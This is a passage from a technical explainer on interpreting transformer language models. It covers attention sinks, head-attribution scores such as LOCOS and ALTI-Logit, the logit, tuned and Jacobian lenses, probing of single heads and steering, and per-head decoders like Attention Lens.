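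Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average but made up only 14.2% of the attention blocks' output, as measured by contribution weights. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the figures were 63.2% and 24.3%. They list identical figures for the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions, so one of those rows may be a copying error.

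A small contribution doesn't make a sink unimportant, because weight on the sink is weight that other positions don't get. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes this as an implicit gate. If the sink $s$ has a value vector close to zero, the head output is approximately

$$a_i \approx (1-A_{is})\sum_{j\neq s}\frac{A_{ij}}{1-A_{is}}\,z_j .$$

The sum is what the head would write without the sink, and the factor in front scales it down. In the example, removing position 1 would move all of head A's weight to position 2 and raise the head's contribution from 1.50 to 14.1. The 0.09 credited to position 1 correctly measures what that position supplies, but its main effect is to reduce what position 2 contributes.

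The sink's value vector can matter too. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that sinks have short value vectors in five open models, but these vectors point slightly away from those of other tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same in Llama, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they gradually shrank the sink's value vector to zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They conclude that sinks cancel the small, unwanted contributions that accumulate from many weakly attended tokens. The experiment shows that the model relies on the vector, but cancellation is only one possible reason.

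Models that process images also have sinks. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for parts of an image that lie outside the object in question and receive at least 100 times the attention they would get if it were spread evenly. In four models, these sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. When the researchers edited the sinks' keys so that they no longer attracted attention, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and most of the freed attention went to the sink in the text. The most-attended part of the image was never on the object before the edit. Afterwards, it was on the object in 16% to 72% of images, even though the object had gained no attention.

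Gemma 4 was an exception. Most of its layers can read only a limited number of positions back, so tokens in the question often can't attend to the sink at the start of the text. They attend heavily to a few parts of the image instead. These parts have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the output of those layers. The same edit changed Gemma 4's predictions far more than those of the other four models. Analysts should therefore check what a heavily attended position contributes before dismissing it as a sink.

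### Finding heads that retrieve an answer

Gema and colleagues' method for finding heads that retrieve an answer from a long text, introduced above, is called Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS). They used NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides a statement (the needle) in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and asks a question that shares few words with the needle. A head might read from "Kiasma", a museum named in the needle, and raise the logit of "Yuki", the person the question is about.

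An earlier score, by Wu and colleagues, credits a head when the position it attends to most lies in the needle and holds the same token the model generates. This works when the model copies its answer. On NoLiMa, the attended token is rarely the answer, and the best head's score was 0.03, compared with 0.97 on a literal version of the task.

LOCOS instead starts from the contribution of each position to the logit of the correct answer token $y$:

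$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; w_y\cdot z_j .$$

It then compares the needle, which has $n$ tokens, with the rest of the $N$ positions:

$$S = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{needle}}\phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{needle}}\phi_j .$$

The fraction scales the second sum down to the average contribution of a stretch of text as long as the needle. A head's final score is the average of $S$ over every step at which the model generates a correct answer token. In a made-up example, a 12-token needle contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 positions contribute 58.3 in total. The second sum scales down to 0.23, so $S$ is about 4.5. A high score therefore means that the needle contributes much more than an average stretch of other text of the same length, even if most of the total contribution comes from outside the needle.

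The formula leaves out the final normalisation, including its learned scale. It also uses a single logit rather than a difference between logits, so it can give a high score to a head that raises every logit equally.

Gema and colleagues tested the ranking on six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion. They disabled the top heads by replacing each head's query with its average, a form of mean ablation. Disabling the top 50 heads lowered Qwen3-8B's overlap score (ROUGE-L) from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the 50 heads chosen by the strongest attention-based baseline, Wu's score computed on the literal task, lowered it only to 0.292. Disabling the heads chosen by LOCOS also brought the scores of four other models close to zero, and Qwen3-32B's to about 0.1. The models could still recall facts from training and do simple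 arithmetic, so disabling the heads had not simply stopped them from producing sensible answers.

Unlike Wu's score, LOCOS uses the OV circuit and compares the needle with the surrounding text. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers kept the comparison but replaced $\phi_j$ with the attention weight. Disabling the 50 heads chosen by this attention-only control left Qwen3-8B at 0.148. So about half of LOCOS's advantage over the baseline on this model came from the comparison, and the rest came from the OV circuit. LOCOS also did better than the control on Qwen3-32B (0.077 against 0.346) and Gemma-3-12B, and about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo.

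The order reversed on Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads chosen by the attention-only control lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. The researchers tried correcting the projection with a trained map for each layer, which should account for some of what later layers do to a head's output. This closed much of the gap when they disabled many heads, but the heads it ranked highest did less damage when disabled. Gemma 3 also normalises the attention block's output before adding it to the residual stream, a step that the LOCOS formula omits. This omission could distort the ranking, although the smaller Gemma has the same step and showed no reversal.

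Gema and colleagues disabled the bottom-ranked heads, which contribute mainly from outside the needle, and this did little damage in any of the six models. They designed the test to answer the objection that, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, disabling the selected heads is bound to hurt the answer whether or not they retrieve anything.

That only partly answers the objection. A head also gets a negative score if it reads the needle and lowers the answer's logit, as the copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 would, and disabling such a head shouldn't hurt performance. The intervention also changes only the query, so a head that spreads its attention over the whole text could keep adding much the same vector, and the test would not have removed its contribution.

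For two of the models, the researchers compared LOCOS with activation patching. They copied one head's activation from a run with the needle into a run without it, and measured how far the output moved towards the right answer. The two top-ten lists shared only two heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. Some disagreement is expected. LOCOS counts only direct contributions, so it misses heads that work through later components and overrates heads whose output later components cancel. Patching one head at a time can miss heads that back each other up. The researchers therefore claim only that the top LOCOS heads matter as a group, not that each one matters individually.

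### From positions to input tokens

By the middle of a model, the residual stream at each position contains information that earlier heads brought from other positions, so a large contribution from the position of "report" may come partly from other words. The same applies to encoder–decoder models such as ODEFormer, whose cross-attention reads encoder vectors that may already combine several time points.

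ALTI-Logit, a method from Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, traces contributions back to the input tokens. At each layer it computes how much each position contributes to a logit through the attention block. It also estimates what proportion of each position's stream came from each input token, by multiplying together estimates of the mixing in all the earlier layers. If $c_j^{\,l}$ is the contribution of position $j$ in layer $l$, and $M_{js}^{\,l-1}$ is the share of input token $s$ in the stream there, the token's total is

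$$C_s=\sum_{l}\sum_{j} c_j^{\,l}\,M_{js}^{\,l-1}.$$

Suppose two positions contribute 10 and 4 to a logit in some layer, and the word "upon" makes up half of the first position's stream and a quarter of the second's. That layer then adds 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 to the total for "upon".

For the text "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have". ALTI-Logit traces this preference to "report", the singular subject, although the plural "Impressionists" is closer to the verb. Ferrando and colleagues ran similar tests on several kinds of grammatical agreement and on sentences like the one about Mary and John, checking how highly each method ranked the word that should decide the answer. ALTI-Logit did better than methods based on gradients or on deleting words. A simpler version that ignored mixing did about as well overall, but ALTI-Logit was better when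 the deciding word was far from the prediction. These tests assume that the model relies on the same word a linguist would, which is plausible for models that usually get the answer right.

The method's weak point is the proportional split. A token that makes up half of a vector may not account for half of the vector's effect on a logit, because that effect depends on direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone make a related criticism, that the distance measure used to estimate the mixing can't distinguish a token that reinforces the output from one that opposes it.

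### When an attention map is enough

Attention maps remain a sensible place to start. The model computes the weights anyway, and reading them doesn't require choosing a target token. Activation patching, by comparison, needs a separate run for every head. On the models where Gema and colleagues used both patching and LOCOS, patching took roughly a hundred times as much computation. Maps are also the right evidence for questions about the QK circuit, such as whether a head always reads from the previous token.

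An attention map can suggest what a head does, and the analyst can then check this against the head's contributions. The *LM Transparency Tool* (2024), by Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, displays maps of both side by side for this reason. Attention weights and contributions are often fairly similar after the first token. In the Llama model studied by Cunningham and Muça Cirone, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights for later tokens, but only 8% for the first token. Multiplying the attention weights by the cosine similarity between each position's vector and the output raised the figure for later tokens to 83%.

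For literal copying, an attention map can be enough. Gema and colleagues show that LOCOS and Wu's attention-based score agree when the head's OV output points towards the token it reads, the unembedding rows of different tokens are nearly perpendicular, and one position receives most of the attention weight. Attention-based rankings can also do better than LOCOS on tasks that involve some copying. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, disabling the heads chosen by Wu's score hurt performance more than disabling those chosen by LOCOS in both Gemma models and in OLMo.

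A head's attention map is a reasonable guide to which token it promotes only after a test of the OV circuit has shown that the head copies what it reads. The name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 Small have similar attention maps, and only their OV circuits distinguish them.

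## How head readouts compare with the logit lens and with probing

Head readouts, lenses and probes can give different results for the same model and input, usually because they measure different things. A head readout decodes one head's vector, a lens decodes the whole residual stream, and a probe tests for a property the analyst chose, such as whether a statement is true.

### The logit lens as a sum over heads

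The logit lens applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer $l$:

$$\operatorname{lens}(x^{l}) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{norm}(x^{l})\big).$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), after noticing that the middle layers of GPT-2 often already gave a good guess at the next token. The lens shows the model's guess after each layer, while direct logit attribution shows how much each component changes that guess.

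The two are closely related because the stream is a running sum. Write $\Delta$ for the direct logit attribution of a vector, with the normalisation scale frozen at its value for the final stream. Then

$$\Delta(x^{l}) = \Delta(x^{0}) + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Delta(a^{k,h}) + \Delta(m^{k})\Big).$$

With frozen normalisation, the logit lens at a layer is therefore the sum of all the direct logit attributions up to that layer. In the example of the model choosing between "+" and "−", the stream and its readings develop as follows:

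| Stream after | Vector | "−" minus "+" | Frozen scale | Own scale | Probability of "−" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.6, 0.8) | +0.2 | +0.070 | +0.283 | 57% |
| Attention | (2.6, 3.3) | +0.7 | +0.245 | +0.236 | 56% |
| MLP | (3.0, 2.7) | −0.3 | −0.105 | −0.105 | 47% |

Before scaling, head A contributes +1.5 to the reading and head B contributes −1.0. Together they move it from +0.2 to +0.7 across the attention layer, which looks like a mild push towards "−". Heads also offset each other in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, where head 10.0 pushes towards the correct name and head 10.7 pushes away from it. A logit lens before and after that layer's attention block would show only a net shift away from the correct name.

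The standard logit lens normalises each stream by that stream's own scale, as in the last two columns, instead of freezing the scale. This can reverse the direction of a change. The attention layer adds 0.5 in favour of "−", yet the reading drops from 0.283 to 0.236 because the stream has become about four times as long. So the change in a logit lens reading from one layer to the next is a poor measure of what the layer contributed. The ranking of tokens within a layer is more reliable. With RMSNorm it doesn't depend on the scale, although with layer normalisation the learned shift can alter it.

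### Why early layers read poorly

In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, nostalgebraist found that the readings typically progressed from nonsense in some very early layers to words of roughly the right kind, and then to better guesses. After the text "model with 175", for example, an intermediate guess was "million", while the model's final prediction was a comma and the actual text continued with "billion". The input tokens almost never appeared in the readings, even in the first few layers.

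As nostalgebraist points out, each layer could rotate the stream into new coordinates without losing any information, and applying the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does, would then produce nonsense. Two features of transformers make this less likely. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to preserve the coordinates. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

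These tendencies are weaker in some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the logit lens's top token was often the input token.

Belrose and colleagues argue that the logit lens can give distorted readings partly because it sets all later updates to zero, whereas the model's output comes from the intermediate stream plus those updates. If later layers add a similar vector on every input, zero is a bad substitute, and the lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding to a kind of vector that these operations never normally receive. The stream's coordinates also drift between layers. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance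 of its entries became less similar as the layers got further apart. In some models, a few entries with very large variance appear partway through the layers and distort the readings further.

The logit lens is also biased towards some tokens regardless of the input. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared this average with that of the model's final predictions. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For comparison, the final predictions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model differed from those of the 12-billion-parameter version by 0.0068 bits. A token that tops the list at layer 10 may therefore top it for almost any text, so logit lens readings need a baseline, as the token lists of single heads do.

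Direct logit attribution uses the same unembedding matrix as the logit lens, and its list of top tokens for an early head can be just as meaningless. But its value for a given pair of tokens still correctly measures the head's direct contribution to the difference between their logits, because the head's vector stays in the residual stream sum until the end.

### The tuned lens can read ahead

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to correct for drift and for the missing updates. It applies a trained affine map, consisting of a matrix $A_l$ and a bias $b_l$, before the logit lens:

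$$\operatorname{tuned}(x^{l}) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{norm}(A_l x^{l} + b_l)\big).$$

The matrix converts the coordinates of layer $l$ into those of the final layer, and the bias stands in for the average of the later updates. Each layer has its own map, which starts as the identity and is trained to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Their lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and was much less biased towards particular tokens.

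The main objection to the tuned lens is that, because its map is trained to match the final prediction, it can learn what later layers usually do and display an answer before the model has computed it. Suppose the MLP in the example adds (0.4, −0.6) on every input. The best possible map after the attention layer is then the identity matrix with a bias of (0.4, −0.6). With this map, the tuned lens gives −0.3 before scaling, in favour of "+". This matches the final output exactly, but the stream at that point favours "−" by 0.7, and the MLP that changes the answer hasn't run yet.

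Belrose and colleagues point out that they train the tuned lens to match the model's own predictions rather than correct answers, so training doesn't reward it for learning anything the model hasn't learned. The lens could still extract an answer at layer $l$ that the model itself computes only in later layers. In a causal test, they identified the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens's output, removed them from the model's own activations, and found that these directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too. The lens therefore relies on much the same information as the model, but the test doesn't show at which layer the model turns this information into an answer.

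The strongest evidence for reading ahead comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They applied several lenses to Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but only in the upper layers.

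They also compared the trained maps with the identity. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and removing the bias made its predictions nearly match the logit lens's. The bias is the same for every input, so the tuned lens's advantage in these layers does not come from using the input better. The tuned lens is still the right choice for measuring how well the final prediction can be forecast from a given layer. Decoders trained on single heads, such as Attention Lens, raise the same concern about what the training adds.

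### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, as an alternative that isn't trained to match the output. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. The J-lens uses the Jacobian from the stream at layer $l$ and position $t$ to the final stream at the same or a later position $t'$, averaged over positions and over many texts:

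$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t'}}{\partial x^{l}_{t}}\right], \qquad \operatorname{lens}_J(x^{l}) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{norm}(J_l\, x^{l})\big).$$

To compute the average, the analyst runs the model on each text and backpropagates once for each entry of the final stream. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, but the lens was better than the others at finding intermediate steps with as few as 10 texts. The method needs no labels or training objective. The average is computed once per model, and each reading then takes one extra matrix multiplication. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ is the identity.

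In the example, the MLP adds the same vector whatever the stream contains, so it has no effect on the Jacobian. The J-lens after the attention layer therefore gives +0.7 before scaling, the same as the logit lens, while the tuned lens gives −0.3.

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts, each prompt requiring a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They checked how highly each lens ranked that concept at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, though only modestly better than the logit lens on two of them. The tuned lens did worst overall and recovered almost none of the concepts in two sets. In prompts that chain several facts together, removing the J-lens's direction for the intermediate concept also changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction.

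The ranking was very different when the researchers measured how well each lens predicted the next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, since they designed the J-lens to show what an activation could lead the model to say at any later point.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Anthropic invited to comment, makes a similar point in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up "basketball" at the word "Jordan", long before any question about sport appears. The next token is unlikely to be "basketball", so a lens aimed at the next token may miss it. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's measurements. Most of the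 measured improvement over the logit lens therefore comes from including later positions.

#### What an average Jacobian captures

Researchers disagree about why the J-lens and a fitted map should differ. Nanda argues that a fitted map learns everything that usually accompanies a concept, including what later layers will compute from it. A tiny change to the residual stream doesn't trigger that further computation, so the Jacobian picks up only what the stream already contains.

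Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, complicate this explanation. They show that if the activations $x$ follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian of a function $f$ is exactly the slope of the best linear fit by least squares:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(x)] = \operatorname{Cov}(f(x),x)\,\operatorname{Cov}(x)^{-1}.$$

In that case, a least-squares map and a Jacobian would capture the same associations and differ only in the bias. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real activations are far from Gaussian, since a few entries are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues themselves treat the Gaussian case as an approximation. They find that its error is largest in early layers, as is the error from replacing the later layers with any linear map, which would explain why the J-lens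 is noisy there. The bias alone accounts for the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in the worked example and in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, so neither argument is needed to explain those results.

Averaging can also hide a direction's effects. If a direction raises a token's logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero and the J-lens misses it. Ostrow and colleagues show that the lens favours directions whose effects grow across layers, stay similar at later positions and are consistent across contexts. They also found that the average Jacobian of four open models differed markedly from the Jacobians of individual texts.

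A later variant, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, is meant to reduce the noise. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), it sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and takes a weighted combination of the averages. The weights come from tasks with known intermediate steps, so this version does need labels.

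Both versions still describe an activation with single tokens, and many concepts have no token of their own. A Patchscope avoids this limit by inserting the activation into the model's run on another prompt designed to elicit a description, then letting the model generate the answer. The model does further computation in this second run, so the description may include associations that the original activation didn't contain.

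#### The Jacobian lens on single heads

The J-lens uses one matrix per layer, so its reading can be split among components, just as the logit lens's can. Multiplying a head's output by $J_l$ before applying the unembedding matrix includes the average effect of later layers, which direct logit attribution leaves out. The tuned lens's reading doesn't split as cleanly, because it includes a bias that doesn't come from any head.

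Gurnee and colleagues used J-lens directions to find heads that carry concepts from one position to another. In the layers where the lens works best, they selected the top 1% of heads by how strongly and faithfully their OV circuits copy these directions. When they set the outputs of these heads to zero, 67% of the J-lens's top 25 tokens remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they disabled random heads from the same layers. The model's top prediction for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. These heads move a lot of information that has little immediate effect on the output, so direct logit attribution on the next token would tend to underrate them.

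#### Tests on GPT-2

The J-lens has done poorly in independent tests on GPT-2. One test compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, with a virtual tie at the remaining layer. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 did not change the result. The J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead.

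The next-token result agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues reported for Claude, so it isn't a failure to replicate their main claim. The result for later tokens is more troubling because the J-lens averages over later outputs. Still, neither measurement tests whether the lens finds a known intermediate concept, the task on which Gurnee and colleagues base their case. Nanda reports replicating the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a much larger open model.

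A separate analysis of GPT-2 Medium suggests a possible cause. The strongest directions in the fitted Jacobian amplified the stream about ten times as much as the model's direct residual path, and gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix improved the Jacobian's next-token score at every layer. At layer 12 the score rose to 0.294, slightly above the logit lens's 0.275. Parts of this analysis used only 32 samples.

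GPT-2 may be too small for the method, or the logit lens may just be hard to improve on for this model. Belrose and colleagues had already noted that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2. On a small model, an analyst should try both lenses on examples with a known intermediate step before trusting the more elaborate one.

### How probing works

An analyst can use a probe to look for any property they can label, including ones with no corresponding token, whereas a lens gives results only in terms of output tokens. Researchers were using probes long before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed, though Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) note in *Unboxing the Black Box* that many now count probing among the field's methods.

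Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an activation encodes the truth of a statement.

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. Run the model on every statement and store the activation $a$ at a fixed place, such as the last token of the statement.
3. Fit a simple classifier to part of the data. A linear probe computes $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)})$, the estimated probability that the statement is true, and training finds the weights $w$ and the bias $b$.
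4. Measure the probe's accuracy on statements it has not seen, and compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the commoner label.
5. Train the same kind of probe on a control task to find out how much it can learn by memorising.

Held-out data is essential because a linear probe has one weight per entry of the activation. If the activation has 4,096 entries, the probe can fit almost any 4,000 labelled examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

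Held-out accuracy can still mislead if the same words occur in both the training and held-out data. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to address this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, a control task gives each word a fixed random label, so "dog" might always be 1 and "run" always 0. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. An accuracy of 97% is much less impressive if the same probe reaches 92% on random labels than if it reaches 60%.

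A control task tests the probe, but it can't correct bad labels. If the true statements in the dataset are shorter than the false ones, the probe may detect length instead of truth. Even a selective probe with good labels shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Belrose and colleagues argue that causal tests are especially important for probes because probes can rely on features unrelated to the model's performance.

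### Probes on single head outputs

A probe on the residual stream can't tell which component supplied the information, so researchers also train one probe per head. They generally use the head's result vector $r$, before the output matrix. This loses nothing, because a linear probe on the head output is also a linear probe on the result vector:

$$w\cdot(W_O^{h} r) = \big((W_O^{h})^{\top}w\big)\cdot r .$$

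The result vector is also much shorter, so the probe has fewer weights and less room to memorise.

In the best-known case, *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li and colleagues trained a probe for truthfulness on every head of a language model and ranked the heads by the probes' accuracy on validation data. Only some heads were strongly related to truthfulness. They then shifted the activations of the top-ranked heads in the "truthful" direction while the model generated its answers, and left the other heads alone to disturb the model less.

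When an analyst selects the best of many heads by validation accuracy, that accuracy tends to overestimate how well the head performs. With 200 validation statements, half of them true, an uninformative head will score 50% on average, but the best of 1,024 such heads will score about 61% by chance if their errors are independent. The analyst should therefore measure the selected head's accuracy again on data not used to select it.

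In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) used a similar approach to study whether a model is about to answer a mathematics problem correctly. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-12B for short answers without explanation, and stored every head's result vector just before the answer began. For each head, they subtracted the average vector before incorrect answers from the average before correct ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. The resulting direction $\theta^{h}$ is a simple linear probe. Most heads carried information about correctness.

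Dutta and colleagues applied the method of Li's group to these models, choosing the heads with the most accurate probes and steering along the probes' directions. This improved performance little or not at all, and sometimes made it much worse. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 40.8% to 23.6%, and Qwen's from 53.8% to 30.6%.

They therefore chose heads by projecting onto the output tokens. First they compared how often the model began its correct and incorrect answers with each token, which gives a vector of differences $\Delta p$ with one entry per token. They then scored each head by how much a shift along its own direction would change the logits of those tokens:

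$$s^{h} = \Delta p \cdot \big(W_U W_O^{h}\,\sigma^{h}\theta^{h}\big).$$

Here $\sigma^{h}$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along $\theta^{h}$. Apart from the missing final normalisation, this is the direct logit attribution of a probe's direction. Steering the top-scoring heads raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 16 percentage points on average.

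This shows that the heads with the best probes aren't necessarily the ones to change. The directions also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of heads, although Dutta and colleagues report that steering randomly chosen heads brought no reliable benefit either. The tokens in $\Delta p$ also affect which heads score well. Correct answers tended to begin with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign, so the score favours heads that make the model start with "To". In the paper's examples, the steered model starts with "To" and works through the problem in a few lines, whereas the unsteered model states an answer at once. The heads may have more to do with how the model starts its answer than with information about whether the answer is right.

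### Where projection and probes disagree

A probe can find information in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. Suppose the residual stream in the example has a third entry, and both unembedding rows end in zero, so the logits don't depend on it. Head B writes (1.5, 0.5, 1) when the formula so far contains an open bracket and (1.5, 0.5, −1) when it doesn't. No other component uses the third entry. The final stream is then (3.0, 2.7, 1) or (3.0, 2.7, −1), which have the same length and give the same logits. Direct logit attribution and the final logit lens reading are identical in the two cases, but a probe on head B's output predicts whether there is an open bracket with 100% accuracy.

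In this version the MLP adds the same vector whether or not there is a bracket, so the model never uses the information. If the MLP instead read the third entry and raised the logit of "+" after an open bracket, head B would affect the output through the MLP. In both versions, the probe's accuracy would be 100% and head B's direct contribution before scaling would be −1.0. Telling them apart requires changing the head's output and observing how the MLP responds.

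The opposite disagreement occurs when a head writes the same vector on every input. If head A always writes (0.5, 2.0), it contributes +1.5 towards "−" each time, but a probe can't predict anything from a vector that never varies. Low probe accuracy therefore doesn't mean that a head is unimportant.

Gurnee and colleagues found a case where the model uses information that a lens doesn't show. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage set in the past, preceded by a question about either what word comes next or when the events took place. With the first question, the model's predictions fitted the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the J-lens's top tokens within the passage. It did appear with the second question. Both tasks required the tense, but only the second question led the model to represent it in a form that the lens could decode.

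They also measured how much of a concept's representation a token-based readout covers. For each concept, they recorded the residual stream just before the model answered a request to talk about it, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The resulting vector is much like the direction a difference-of-means probe would use. They approximated it with the 16 best-fitting J-lens directions, which accounted for only 6–7% of its variance. A probe can also use the remaining 93% or so.

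The small part that the J-lens covers matters most for what the model reports when asked. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced part of the item's representation with the corresponding part of another item's. Replacing only the part that the J-lens covers put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest, with changes of the same size, did so in only 5%. When the researchers suppressed the part that the J-lens covers, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, so the rest evidently supports much of its routine processing.

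The table lists what each method requires and where it tends to go wrong.

| Method | What it reads | What it needs | Question it answers | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | One head output | One run and two tokens to compare | How much does this head add directly to the logit difference? | Misses effects through later components |
| Logit lens | The residual stream at one layer | One run | Which tokens would the model favour if later layers added nothing? | Hides heads that oppose each other; often reads early layers poorly |
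| Tuned lens | The residual stream at one layer | A trained affine map for each layer | What final prediction can be forecast from this layer? | Can show an answer before the model has computed it |
| Jacobian lens | The residual stream or one head output | An average Jacobian for each layer | Which tokens does this activation make more likely, now or later, in an average context? | Misses effects that vary with context and concepts without a token; noisy in early layers |
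| Patchscope | Any activation | A second prompt that invites a description | How does the model describe this activation? | The second run can add associations |
| Probe on the residual stream | The residual stream at one layer | Labelled examples, held-out data and a control task | Is this property present at this layer? | Can succeed on information the model never uses |
| Probe on one head | One head's result vector or output | The same, plus fresh data after choosing among heads | Does this head carry the property? | The best of many heads can look good by chance; misses heads whose output never varies |

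## Training a separate decoder for each head

Projecting a head's output through the unembedding matrix shows what the head adds directly to the logits, but the resulting token lists are often hard to interpret, especially for heads in early layers. Some researchers have trained a separate decoder for each head to address this. Training can make the lists much more readable, but the tokens it adds to them may come from the training and not from the head.

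### How Attention Lens works

Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Lens*, trained one decoder, or lens, for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. A lens is a matrix $L^{l,h}$ with one row per vocabulary token and one column per entry of the residual stream. Multiplying a head output by its lens gives a score for every token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q^{l,h} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(L^{l,h} a^{l,h}\big).$$

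Training leaves the model unchanged. It runs the model on text from BookCorpus, a collection of books, and compares the lens's probabilities $q$ with the model's own final prediction $p$. It then adjusts the lens to reduce the KL divergence between them:

$$L^{l,h}_{*} = \arg\min_{L}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q^{l,h}\,\Vert\,p\big).$$

The tuned lens is also trained to match the model's final prediction, but it keeps the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix as its last steps. Attention Lens replaces both with the trained matrix. Each lens has the same shape as the unembedding matrix, so the method in effect trains 144 new unembedding matrices, each to predict the model's output from a single head.

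The name "attention lens" also has an unrelated meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Via Learning Differential Equations*, a project report on ODEFormer by Slepukhin, Akinkugbe and colleagues, uses it for plotting heads' attention patterns, both as raw weights and in a value-weighted version. These plots involve no trained decoder and don't produce tokens.

### What 144 lenses cost

GPT-2 Small has a residual stream of width 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the number of parameters in each lens is

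$$768 \times 50{,}257 = 38{,}597{,}376 .$$

All 144 lenses together have about 5.5 billion parameters, roughly 45 times as many as the model. Sakarvadia and colleagues trained the twelve lenses of each layer as a group on 40 A100 GPUs, for about 250,000 steps. Each group took about 1,200 GPU-hours, so the whole model took about 14,400. In *Mind Your Manners*, a 2024 conference paper, Pettyjohn retrained the lenses for only about 21,000 steps, using a tenth of the compute.

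Training a separate lens for each head becomes impractical for larger models. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* that it would need about 538 billion lens parameters.

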